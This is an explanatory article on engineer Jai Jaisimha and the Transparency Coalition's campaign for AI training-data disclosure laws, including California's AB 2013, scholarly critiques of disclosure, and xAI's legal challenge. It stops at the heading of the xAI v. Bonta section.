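# Jai Jaisimha's campaign for AI training-data transparency laws

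## Who Jai Jaisimha is and how the Transparency Coalition began

Jai Jaisimha is a Seattle engineer and technology entrepreneur who campaigns for state laws that would make AI developers disclose the data used to train their models. In October 2023 he and Rob Eleveld, a former software executive, founded the nonprofit Transparency Coalition.AI (the Coalition, or TCAI). The group backed AB 2013, California's 2024 law requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It has since expanded its work to chatbots and child safety.

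Training data is the text, images, sound and other material from which an AI model learns. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the patterns in this material, so programmers don't write the model's rules themselves. The data's contents and gaps therefore shape what the model can do and where it goes wrong.

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text, images, audio or video resembling the material it was trained on. Older predictive systems produce a score or category, such as the likelihood that a payment is fraudulent, and often learn from a fairly small set of records that a company owns or licenses. Large generative models need far more material, and developers have taken much of it from the open web. Disclosing training data therefore matters to authors, photographers and anyone with personal details online, most of whom have never dealt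 with an AI company.

### A career spent on data

Jaisimha took his first AI class in the late 1980s and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Washington in 1996. According to Gillam (2024) in *A call for AI data transparency*, his research applied statistical pattern recognition, the mathematics of finding regularities in data. He also worked on computer vision and imaging, and he learned how to select data and build and test a model during an internship at a startup that did research for government agencies.

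He told Gillam that he had built early versions of AI models similar to today's. The similarity lies more in the underlying statistics than in the systems themselves, since current generative models rest on neural network designs from 2017 and later. Jaisimha made a similar point in a June 2024 interview for the *Gen AI Series* of From Startup to Exit, a Seattle podcast for entrepreneurs, saying that what he had pitched to investors as AI over the previous 15 or 20 years was something very different.

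Jaisimha worked on the digital distribution of music and video at RealNetworks, AOL and Microsoft. According to a biography on From Startup to Exit's *Jai Jaisimha* page, those projects protected both users' privacy and copyright holders. He also worked at Amazon and Medio, then founded and ran Appnique, a startup that applied machine learning to mobile advertising. He later became chief technology officer of Hitch Works, which used language models to help employers and staff plan careers around skills. ServiceNow, a business software company, bought Hitch Works in 2022.

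Jaisimha says he learned a routine from all this. "It's not just about making a cool demo," he told Gillam. A company has to collect its data, remove errors, duplicates and material that does not belong, test the model rigorously on examples outside its training data, and keep checking performance automatically. By that standard, the new generative systems looked carelessly made to him. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he had always liked applying AI to constrained problems and had grown worried about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices".

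It is the outlook of someone who built narrow products for business customers, where the developer can specify in advance what the data should contain. It is unclear how far this outlook applies to general-purpose models, whose developers want breadth above all.

In September 2023 Jaisimha became an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. The post gave him access to researchers there, including Chirag Shah, who runs the university's Responsibility in AI Systems and Experiences group. Jaisimha has put that group in touch with Washington legislators.

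### The campfire and the first money

Eleveld served five years as a US Navy submarine officer and then ran four technology companies, two of which he had to shut down. The last, Ekata, sold identity verification and fraud detection, and Mastercard bought it in 2021 for $850 million. Eleveld told From Startup to Exit that Ekata had been spending about $11 million a year on licensed data, against revenue in the high $60 millions, which made data its largest cost after staff. Ekata had therefore paid for the kind of material that, in his view, generative AI companies were taking without paying.

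The two men had known each other socially for more than 15 years. Eleveld had been brooding on AI since about June 2023, as he was leaving Mastercard. He raised the subject around a campfire on an annual camping trip, held that year on Whidbey Island, north of Seattle. A week later, Jaisimha emailed him to suggest they meet to talk further. Eleveld had first looked for an existing organization to help, but concluded that none was doing quite what he had in mind.

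Both founders date the Coalition to October 2023. The legal entity is slightly older, since its first tax return, which Siviq's *Transparency Coalition Action Fund* page reproduces, covers a period beginning on September 14. Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were providing the seed money. The return lists $250,000 in contributions by the end of the year, but the public version omits donors' names, so it does not show how much the couple gave. The largest expense was the website, at about $47,000. The organization also paid Jaisimha $30,000 as chair and spent $24,000 on government and public affairs, while Eleveld took no pay.

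### Two legal bodies under one name

Accounts of the Transparency Coalition's legal form seem to conflict. GeekWire's *AI's transparency problem* (March 9, 2024) described it as a 501(c)(4), while the Coalition's donation page, *Support us*, now describes it as a 501(c)(3).

Both labels refer to section 501(c) of the US tax code, which exempts nonprofits from income tax. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return it can't make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can lobby as its main activity, but its donors get no deduction.

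The founders kept their original 501(c)(4), which now operates as the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, and added a charity, Transparency Coalition AI. According to tax data on Siviq, the charity began on April 3, 2024, under its own tax number. The 501(c)(4)'s 2023 return records a change of name. By June 2024, Eleveld was telling interviewers that the two organizations ran in parallel. According to the Coalition's *About us* page, the charity handles research and public education, and the Action Fund handles lobbying.

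| | Transparency Coalition Action Fund | Transparency Coalition AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax status | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) |
| Start | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Contributions in 2023 | $250,000 | none |
| Contributions in 2024 | $200,000 | $435,000 |
| Spending in 2024 | $259,902 | $268,310 |
| Jaisimha's office in 2024 | Chair | Secretary |

In practice, the two bodies overlap. They share an address and paid staff, and together they paid Jaisimha $120,000 in 2024. He reported working 30 hours a week at the Action Fund and 10 at the charity, while Eleveld reported the reverse. The charity declared no lobbying that year, yet the group says on its donation page that its testimony in committee hearings "opens minds and turns votes" and that the charity supports its advocacy. Both statements can be correct, because federal rules do not count technical advice as lobbying when a legislative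 committee requests it in writing. But a donor could not tell from the page which body pays for a given appearance.

Jaisimha said in the June 2024 interview that the Coalition took no corporate funding. This can't be checked against public filings, which omit the donors. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai* profile, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists only one grant, $32,500 from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy in 2025. Nonprofits can lawfully withhold donors' names, and many do, though it is slightly awkward for a group that campaigns for disclosure.

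### States first

Eleveld describes the Coalition's method as filling a gap in a market. Many people want AI policy, including parents, copyright holders, labor groups and academics, but the legislators who could supply it have very little time. He told From Startup to Exit that in about 40 states an elected official has one staff member, who is in effect a scheduler. The Coalition set out to brief legislators individually on how AI works and give them language for bills.

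He argued for starting with states rather than Congress, saying that states act faster and revise their laws more often, and that once one state has passed a law, others can copy much of it in their next session. Eleveld's model was California's consumer privacy law. He counted 17 states with some kind of privacy act by mid-2024, many of them initially modeled on California's. He also expected state laws to put pressure on Congress, because companies would rather follow one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws.

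States did copy one another's privacy laws, but the federal privacy bill that Eleveld thought had a chance in 2024 did not pass that year. A patchwork of state laws can push companies to seek federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, leaving little regulation in its place. By June 2024 the founders had also briefed about 25 congressional staff members, most of them in the Senate.

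Washington and California were natural places to begin because the founders live in Washington and both states are home to leading AI companies, so a law in either reaches well beyond its borders. Jaisimha found the two legislatures very different to work with. Washington's 2024 session lasted about two months. California's legislators each had several experienced aides, and many had backgrounds in technology or family ties to it. He found that this let them examine a bill in more depth.

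Being a nonprofit helped the coalition get meetings with legislators, who usually assume that a visiting engineer is selling something, Jaisimha said. He found meetings easier to get than he ever had as a startup chief executive. The founders' role in drafting bills is less clear. Eleveld claimed in June 2024 that half the language in one California bill was Jaisimha's, but did not name the bill. The Action Fund's own return for 2024, also on Siviq, describes a more modest role, meeting with California legislators and their staff to provide "ongoing information and expertise" on several bills, including AB 2013.

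The Coalition also put a bill tracker on its website in early 2024 so people could look up AI bills in their own state. By late October 2025, the Transparency Coalition (2025) had tracked nearly 600 AI bills in 45 states and counted 73 that had become law. It lobbied directly in far fewer states. Eleveld had hoped to be active in eight or nine in 2025, and that February, Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025) reported work on 11 bills in six states.

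### The first claimed result

In March 2024, five months after the founding, Washington created an AI Task Force to study the technology and recommend legislation. Gillam called it a significant victory for the Coalition. But a news release from the Washington State Attorney General's Office shows that the task force was the idea of Bob Ferguson, then the state's attorney general. Senator Joe Nguyen sponsored the bill. Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force raises AI transparency, accountability as priorities* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that the group's founders worked with legislators to get transparency and training data into the task force's charter.

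Legislative records fit the training-data half of that claim well. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) lists nobody from the Coalition among the witnesses at the two Senate hearings in January 2024, and the bill that passed the Senate on February 8 did not ask for recommendations on training data. Jaisimha testified in support before a House committee on February 20. Staff notes of that hearing, in the Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024), show that a supporter suggested an amendment on "the appropriate and legal use of training data". The committee adopted one the next day, and the same phrase is in the final law, which Governor Jay Inslee signed on March 18.

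The notes do not attribute the suggestion to anyone, and six people spoke in favor of the bill. Still, Jaisimha represented the only group there devoted entirely to training data, and the timing makes the Coalition's account believable. The claim about transparency has less support. The House added a transparency clause before passing the bill on February 29, but the clause was not among the changes the committee made the day after Jaisimha spoke.

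The amendment also gave Washington an odd legal definition of training data. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) defines it as "labeled data" that teaches a model "to make proper decisions". Labeled data is material to which someone has attached the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat". Much predictive AI is trained on such data, but a language model learns mostly from unlabeled text, by predicting the next word. A literal reading would therefore leave out most of the web material that worried Jaisimha. The definition mattered little in this law, which only commissioned advice, but it would matter a great deal in a disclosure law.

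Neither founder joined the 19-member task force, which consisted of legislators, state officials, labor and community advocates, and industry representatives, including one from Microsoft. In its December 2025 interim report, the task force still recommended the training-data disclosure the Coalition wanted. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, the proposal would require developers to publish information about the "provenance, quality, quantity, and diversity" of their training datasets. The legislature did not enact it in 2026.

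## Why Jaisimha wants training data disclosed, and the doubts about it

Jaisimha's campaign began with harms people were already reporting in 2023, such as deepfakes (convincing imitations of real people) and false answers from chatbots. While many others were working on rules for what AI models produce, he and Eleveld chose to look at the data used to train them. In the June 2024 From Startup to Exit interview, *Ensuring Data Transparency for Gen AI models*, Jaisimha said training data appeared to be at the root of many, though not all, of the problems that worried people.

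Jaisimha argues that a model's outputs depend on its inputs, which are gathered with little regard for quality, ownership or legality, and that outsiders can't see what developers have taken. In his view, a law requiring developers to disclose their training data would help buyers choose between products, authors and private individuals assert their rights, and regulators enforce existing laws. Developers would also have a reason to clean up their data, because outsiders could see what they used.

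Jaisimha gives the most detail about how companies collect training data, which he called a "fell-off the truck approach". He said commercial developers generally treat anything publicly available as theirs to use, which is "a very broad tent". If someone posts your personal details without your permission, a developer can collect them as public data. His other examples were YouTube videos, books from collections assembled for research, and newspaper articles behind paywalls. Gillam adds social media posts and illegal material, including child sexual abuse images. Jaisimha also accused companies of quietly rewriting their privacy policies so they could train AI on data people had supplied for something else.

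Some of it may be lawful, and Jaisimha acknowledged that the courts were still deciding whether developers could train commercial models on copyrighted books. But authors can hardly sue or ask for a fee without knowing whether a developer used their work. In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, Matulionyte (2026) counted more than forty legal actions against AI producers in the United States alone, and found that legal scholars had paid much less attention to how rights holders would get this information.

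The Transparency Coalition's unsigned *FAQ* adds a point about competition. While training data stays secret, customers can't tell a company that pays for clean, licensed material from one that scrapes whatever it finds, so the company that pays gets no credit for doing so.

### The pack of gum

Jaisimha's best-known line comes from a hearing on AB 2013, where he told senators that citizens knew more about what went into "this pack of gum" than about AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) dates the hearing to June 25, 2024. The Transparency Coalition's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* gives the line in two slightly different wordings.

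In its FAQ, the Coalition compares datasets to flour, eggs and water, and says the skill lies in the cooking. It argues that a company can therefore list its ingredients without giving away its recipe. Coca-Cola, for example, prints its ingredients on every can but keeps its method secret. The Coalition makes the same argument to developers who call their training data a trade secret. Other advocates, including Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, have adopted the comparison.

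The gum comparison is a good image for legislators but a weaker guide to what disclosure would achieve. A shopper with a peanut allergy knows what to do when a label lists peanuts, but hardly anyone knows how a billion web pages will affect a chatbot. Eleveld prefers to speak of the nutrition label on a cereal box, which instead reports measured properties of the finished food. The nearest equivalent for AI would be test results for the finished model, which a list of datasets can't supply. American gum packs usually list "gum base", a single name for a blend whose makeup the manufacturer keeps private, and a high-level summary of training data can be vague in the same way.

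### Definitions, audits and consent

In March 2024, GeekWire reported that, besides disclosure, the founders wanted standard legal definitions of terms such as AI and training data, a way to audit what data developers had used, and a rule that personal and copyrighted material be opt-in.

The Transparency Coalition later turned the disclosure part into a form, the Data Declaration, which it published in *AI Transparency For the Greater Good*. For each dataset, a developer would fill in 16 fields, including the name, owner, size, license and dates of collection. Several are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the data contain personal information and whether the people concerned opted in.

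The model for the audits is SOC 2, a report in which an outside auditor examines how a technology company protects its customers' data. Business customers often won't sign a contract without one. Eleveld expected a similar auditing industry to develop for training data, with auditors checking that the data was sound and that the developer had obtained it legally.

Opt-in consent is by far the most demanding of these proposals. It requires a company to ask before using people's data, whereas an opt-out rule lets the company use the data until they object. A developer could publish an honest Data Declaration and keep scraping the web, but it could not get permission from everyone whose words appear there. The Data Declaration form is more lenient than the program, since it accepts a claim of fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, as a type of license.

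### How much the inputs explain

In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, gave an unusually direct demonstration that what goes into a model's training affects what comes out. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. Besides filtering text, Moonshot cut such material from reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

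The same test shows that training data leaves much of a model's ability unexplained. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro became far better at hacking even with cyberattack material removed from its training data, presumably because general programming skill carries over. A buyer who read "no cyberattack material" on its label would have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

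In the 2024 interview, the host asked whether disclosure came too late, since companies had already trained their models. Jaisimha replied that developers start from scratch with every improved model, so they always get another chance to clean the data. That is true of many new models, but Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, so it may retain what K3 learned from its data.

He has also described a model as "an excellent parrot", in the Transparency Coalition's *‘We’re starting to see other states act’ on AI*. That view was common in 2024 but is harder to hold now. In 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison notes, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. No training dataset contained the answer. Data shape what a model can do, but a reader can't work out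 its abilities from a list of sources.

### What outsiders can see

Jaisimha's claim that AI companies keep outsiders from knowing what their models are trained on is better supported. Booksellers had been receiving large orders from anonymous buyers who did not seem to care about price, and many suspected the buyers were AI companies. To find out, 404 Media had a bookseller hide an Apple tracking tag in an order of about 1,000 books. The shipment ended up at an Amazon AI training facility, according to the report that Willison summarizes. Specialists also have to guess what models are trained on. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists that model's training datasets as undisclosed. When K3 did poorly on hacking tests, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* could only suggest that the reason was that Moonshot had trained it largely on the outputs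 of Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests.

Outsiders sometimes find serious problems in training data they can inspect. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an open dataset of links to billions of web images, included links to child sexual abuse images. Developers had used the dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel could check the links against databases of known abuse images only because the dataset was open. Outsiders cannot run that check on a company's private dataset. After Thiel's report, the nonprofit that ran LAION-5B took it offline.

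A high-level summary would not have exposed those images, since a developer that didn't know about them could not have listed them. But once Thiel had found them, the public could have used summaries naming LAION-5B to identify which models were trained on it.

### Would curated data stop hallucinations?

Jaisimha blames careless data collection for hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence. Gillam reports the claim that a model with a "transparent, curated dataset" is less prone to them. Eleveld told From Startup to Exit that when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company has lost control of its training data, "pure and simple".

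Research since then supports the milder claim and contradicts Eleveld's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that the usual first stage of training leads to errors even when the data contain none. The authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, compare two tasks, producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. They treat the model as a sorter, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They show that

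rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The subtracted terms are usually small because wrong answers far outnumber right ones (364 to 1 for a person's birthday) and δ, which measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, tends to be small after the first stage of training. So a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones in some area will produce false statements there.

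Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that first stage. Deleting false birthdays from the data would not change this.

Later training can reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. The researchers propose changing the scoring.

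They also expect flawed data to make hallucination worse, and other work supports this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists poor data as one of four sources of hallucination, alongside mathematical limits, badly designed tests and the trade-off between creativity and accuracy. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls the training objective the most basic cause, because it rewards a plausible continuation of a text whether or not it is true. A survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), finds that careful data curation reduces hallucinations significantly.

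Curation helps, but it is separate from transparency, because a developer can clean its data in secret or publish an accurate description of bad data. Moonshot cut the share of false claims on its own test from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, but outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from better data.

### The bet on narrower models

The founders expected disclosure and consent to change what companies built. Eleveld argued that if developers have to license training data, it becomes part of the cost of the product, and they will choose smaller projects, such as detecting pancreatic cancer, over "trying to answer every question ever posed by humanity". Jaisimha said that a model that analyzes proteins does not need to summarize Shakespeare, and that the protein-design startups he met as a mentor generated synthetic data because they could not find what they needed on the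 web. He also accepted a compromise in which a company refines a large general model for one job.

By late 2026, general-purpose models had done much better than this outlook suggested. Constantin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents. Neither is a specialist coding model. If OpenAI's unreleased mathematical model is also general-purpose, as its main products are, then general-purpose models have done better than expected in research mathematics too. Jaisimha's protein example still holds because the right data for that work are scarce and unlike ordinary text.

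Eleveld's prediction has not had a fair test, because it depended on a duty to license that no state has imposed. One reason to doubt it is that the companies that build the largest models can afford to buy thousands of books, and a startup can't. Licensing costs might shrink a startup's project but barely affect a large company's, though Eleveld hoped that such rules would protect entrepreneurs from having their data taken.

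### Three gaps between disclosure and its goals

The fullest scholarly criticism comes from *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by ten Stanford researchers who share Jaisimha's aim. They regard data disclosure as crucial for accountability but think that current laws will mostly fail to deliver it. They identify gaps between a law's goals and the information it requires, between what it requires and what is enforced, and between disclosure and any change in behavior.

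To show the first point, they work out the minimum disclosure each goal would need. The table compares some of their results with what Jaisimha and the Coalition have proposed.

| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure needed, according to Shen and colleagues | Proposal from Jaisimha or the Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data include personal information? | A description of the data and how the developer collected them | Data Declaration |
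| Is my own book or photograph in there? | A way to query the training data | Verification requests |
| Do the data represent the population? | A large random sample, or everything | None, though an auditor with access could check |
| Did the people who labeled the data get fair pay? | Details of the workers and their pay | None |

A statement that a dataset "contains copyrighted information" doesn't tell authors whether it includes their own books. To address this, Jaisimha testified in March 2025 for AB 412, a California bill that would let copyright owners ask whether a developer had used their work. The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento* (2025) says the group wants such verification tools, along with tools for requesting deletion, to be standard across the industry.

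Jaisimha told the committee that keeping track of content and its origin was "rudimentary data engineering practice". Shen and colleagues think it is harder, because a work can appear as a paraphrase, a translation or a fragment on someone else's page. They also cite an experiment in which models reproduced word for word passages that were not in their training data. Both can be right, because a developer can easily record which files it took and from where, but recognizing every copy of a work inside those files is difficult. His proposals do much to close this gap for copyright, but AB 412 would not help people looking for their own personal data.

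More data would not settle every question either. Representative data don't guarantee a fair model, and they aren't necessary for one, because developers can correct for a skewed dataset by giving some examples more weight in training. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask more generally who AI companies' reports are for and what decisions they might inform.

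Shen and colleagues use the food-label comparison, which supporters of disclosure also use, to argue that enforcement would be difficult. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped such sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. If scientific agencies struggle to check vitamin content, a state office with few AI experts will also struggle to check a dataset it can't see. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any particular agency.

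The Coalition's FAQ expects consumers and competitors to catch developers who lie. Competitors sometimes do this in the food industry, as when POM Wonderful, a juice company, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that Coca-Cola marketed as pomegranate juice. But outsiders can't test what went into a model the way a laboratory can test a juice. Eleveld also argued that the risk of lawsuits would make developers think hard before training on personal information. Shen and colleagues argue that the same risk gives developers good reason to disclose as little as possible, because admitting to using protected material invites a lawsuit.

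Independent audits would address this concern, because an auditor could see the data without making them public. But AB 2013 does not provide for audits. AB 1405, another California bill that the Coalition supported, would create a public register of AI auditors, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes the register as preparation in case a future law requires audits.

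The last gap would remain even if every disclosure were complete and true. US home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, yet predatory lending continues. After a law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carries little risk for a company. An AI developer could likewise declare that its data may contain almost anything. And if every capable model has learned from much the same web pages, a customer who objects to this has no other capable model to switch to.

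Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Thiel's work on LAION-5B shows how that can succeed, and the Coalition could do the same. Jaisimha's best answer is opt-in consent, which would change what developers may do whether or not anyone reads a label. It is also the proposal least like a simple ingredients list, and would cost developers the most.

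## California's two transparency laws and xAI's court challenge

AB 2013 covers only the disclosure part of Jaisimha's program, leaving out audits and opt-in consent. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, three days after Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop California from enforcing it.

### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3110* defines a developer as a person, partnership, corporation or government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. Training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Members of the public do not include a company's affiliates or a hospital's medical staff, so the law does not cover tools built only for them. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training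 data?* that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models.

It is less clear whether the law covers a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, advised companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether the law covers them, and its definition seems to include them. But a legislative analysis of the Senate's amendments, reproduced with the California Legislature's *AB 2013* (2024), describes the duty as applying only to a system's original developer, even if a third party later fine-tunes it.

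California Civil Code section 3111 requires a developer to post the documentation on its website before making a new or substantially modified system available to Californians, whether or not they pay. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, so it covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace or providing security, such as by detecting fraud or intrusions. It also exempts defense systems available only to a federal entity.

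The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* does this for all the company's systems in under 300 words.

| Topic in AB 2013 | What OpenAI published | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers | The name of any source or owner |
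| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help systems understand language and the world | What any one dataset is for |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) | Whether that means two trillion or two hundred trillion |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material | Languages, subjects and proportions |
| Copyright, trademark, patent or public domain | Some data may be under copyright, and some are in the public domain | Which works, and how much of the total |
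| Purchase or license | Partners give access to some data | Who the partners are, and whether OpenAI pays them |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | Whose, and what kind |
| Aggregate consumer information (about groups, without identities) | Some data may include it | Which groups |
| Cleaning and processing | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy | Which techniques, and what OpenAI removed |
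| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing | When OpenAI collected any particular dataset |
| Date of first use | 2021 | Which systems used which data |
| Synthetic data | OpenAI uses them | How much, and how it makes them |

The page is somewhat useful to ChatGPT users, who learn that OpenAI may train on what they provide and that they can opt out through its privacy portal. But an illustrator can't find out whether OpenAI used a particular drawing, and a hospital can't find out whether the data included medical journals. Someone choosing between two OpenAI models gets the same information about both.

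The date of first use is puzzling, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Perhaps the company counted only systems that the law covers. OpenAI disclosed far more in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 than in this summary, naming five datasets and giving each one's size and share of the training mix. In 2023, it withheld such details about GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

OpenAI can be more specific when it has to be. The European Union requires its own public summary, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data for one named model and states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one.

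Other developers' California summaries are also vague. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is easier to check because it addresses the topics by number, but it describes its sources only as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave only broad descriptions. Many companies had been waiting for these first examples, and Goodwin expected them to take the same approach.

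It is unclear whether such summaries comply. The law does not define "high-level", as the lawyer Warrington Parker notes, but it does require "the sources or owners of the datasets". On a plain reading, OpenAI's answer to the first topic looks thin, because "publicly available data" is a category that could describe most of the internet.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and local prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices. The state's Justice Department has since requested money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013's disclosure requirement, according to Popular AI.

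### From introduction to signature

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat in the State Assembly, introduced the bill on January 31, 2024. Its text changed a great deal over the next seven months, as a comparison with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) shows.

| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI available to Californians | Generative AI released since January 1, 2022 |
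| What to describe | Each dataset | The datasets together, in a high-level summary |
| Topics | Six, including dates of first and last use | Twelve, including copyright and personal information, but only the date of first use |
| When to publish | Once, by January 1, 2026 | By January 1, 2026, and before each later release or substantial modification |
| Exemptions | None | Three |

The final law requires developers to disclose information on more topics and more often, but it covers fewer systems and allows much vaguer answers. The most important change was dropping the requirement to describe each dataset. Under that requirement, OpenAI could not have answered for all its systems in a few paragraphs.

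Staff of the Assembly privacy committee proposed that change early on, recommending that "a description of each dataset" become "a high-level summary of the datasets". They warned that even if no single detail was proprietary, the details together might let competitors work out exactly what a developer had used. Eleveld testified for the bill, saying that "these are not heavy-handed requirements" and would not inhibit small businesses, according to the Transparency Coalition. The committee approved it 8–1. Oakland Privacy, a supporter, told the committee that without rules on format, disclosures could be useless to anyone but a trained engineer. The law set no format, and the first summaries have been too general to be useful even to engineers.

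The Assembly passed the bill 56–8 in May. Jaisimha then testified before the California Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill 10–1. The committee listed nine supporters, including the Coalition, the California Labor Federation and the Concept Art Association. It also listed eleven opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and associations of bankers and insurers.

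Industry groups also had objections unrelated to secrecy. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that knowing a model's training data would show how well it performed a particular task. TechNet and its allies wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress complained that the words "but not be limited to" before the list of topics left companies unsure what else to publish.

In August the Senate narrowed the bill to generative AI, added the 2022 cutoff, and dropped a requirement for sample values from the data. Developers would now have to say whether they had cleaned their data instead of describing how. By August 20 only Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association were still listed as opponents. The bankers and insurers probably had less reason to object once the bill left out predictive AI, which they use to assess customers.

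Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk* gives the final votes as 38–0 in the Senate and 75–0 in the Assembly, although the legislative record lists 39 senators in favor. One of them was Roger Niello, who had cast the only vote against the bill in committee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024.

In the Transparency Coalition's *Big win for AI transparency* (2024), Eleveld said the Coalition had "partnered closely" with Irwin's office. The committee analyses call the bill "author-sponsored", which in California means that no outside group was its official sponsor. They list the Coalition as a supporter from the first hearing, which is consistent with its claim to have offered suggestions on the text. But the amendments that most shaped the law responded to complaints from industry.

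### The trade-secret dispute

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is not publicly known and that its owner takes steps to protect. Jaisimha told the senators that applying the term to training data was "a false narrative". He argued that developers build generative models from largely the same data, and that the models differ because of ingenuity in the training, which the bill left private. He also asked why the industry loudly announced every licensing deal if the data were such a secret.

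He is right about commonly used web data. The Coalition's unsigned FAQ lists Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, among the sources that many developers have used, and a company can hardly claim that training on Wikipedia is its secret. The licensing deals are weaker evidence, since companies choose which ones to announce. The phrase "largely the same" also leaves out data that a company commissions from experts, generates with other models or collects from its users, and this data may make one model better than another. Moonshot's experience with cyberattack material suggests that choosing the data is part of the ingenuity Jaisimha was willing to let companies keep private.

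Even legislators who backed the bill thought the objection had some merit. The Assembly committee had already softened the text in response, and the Senate committee's analysis called training data "the veritable secret sauce for AI systems". The Coalition uses a similar phrase for what disclosure would not reveal.

xAI takes the industry's position furthest. Its complaint described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a September 2026 court filing, it added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect for their own models.

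This is plausible for an unusual source. If a developer had licensed the archive of an obscure engineering publisher, a competitor who learned the publisher's name could license the same archive. But the summaries that companies have posted seem to offer rivals little they could use. Popular AI reports that xAI's own summary lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The question is harder when the state wants a developer to name an unusual source. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets but does not override the protection that California law generally gives them.

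Jaisimha's argument is also hard to reconcile with his hope that disclosure will help buyers choose between models, because summaries of largely the same data would look similar.

### xAI v. Bonta

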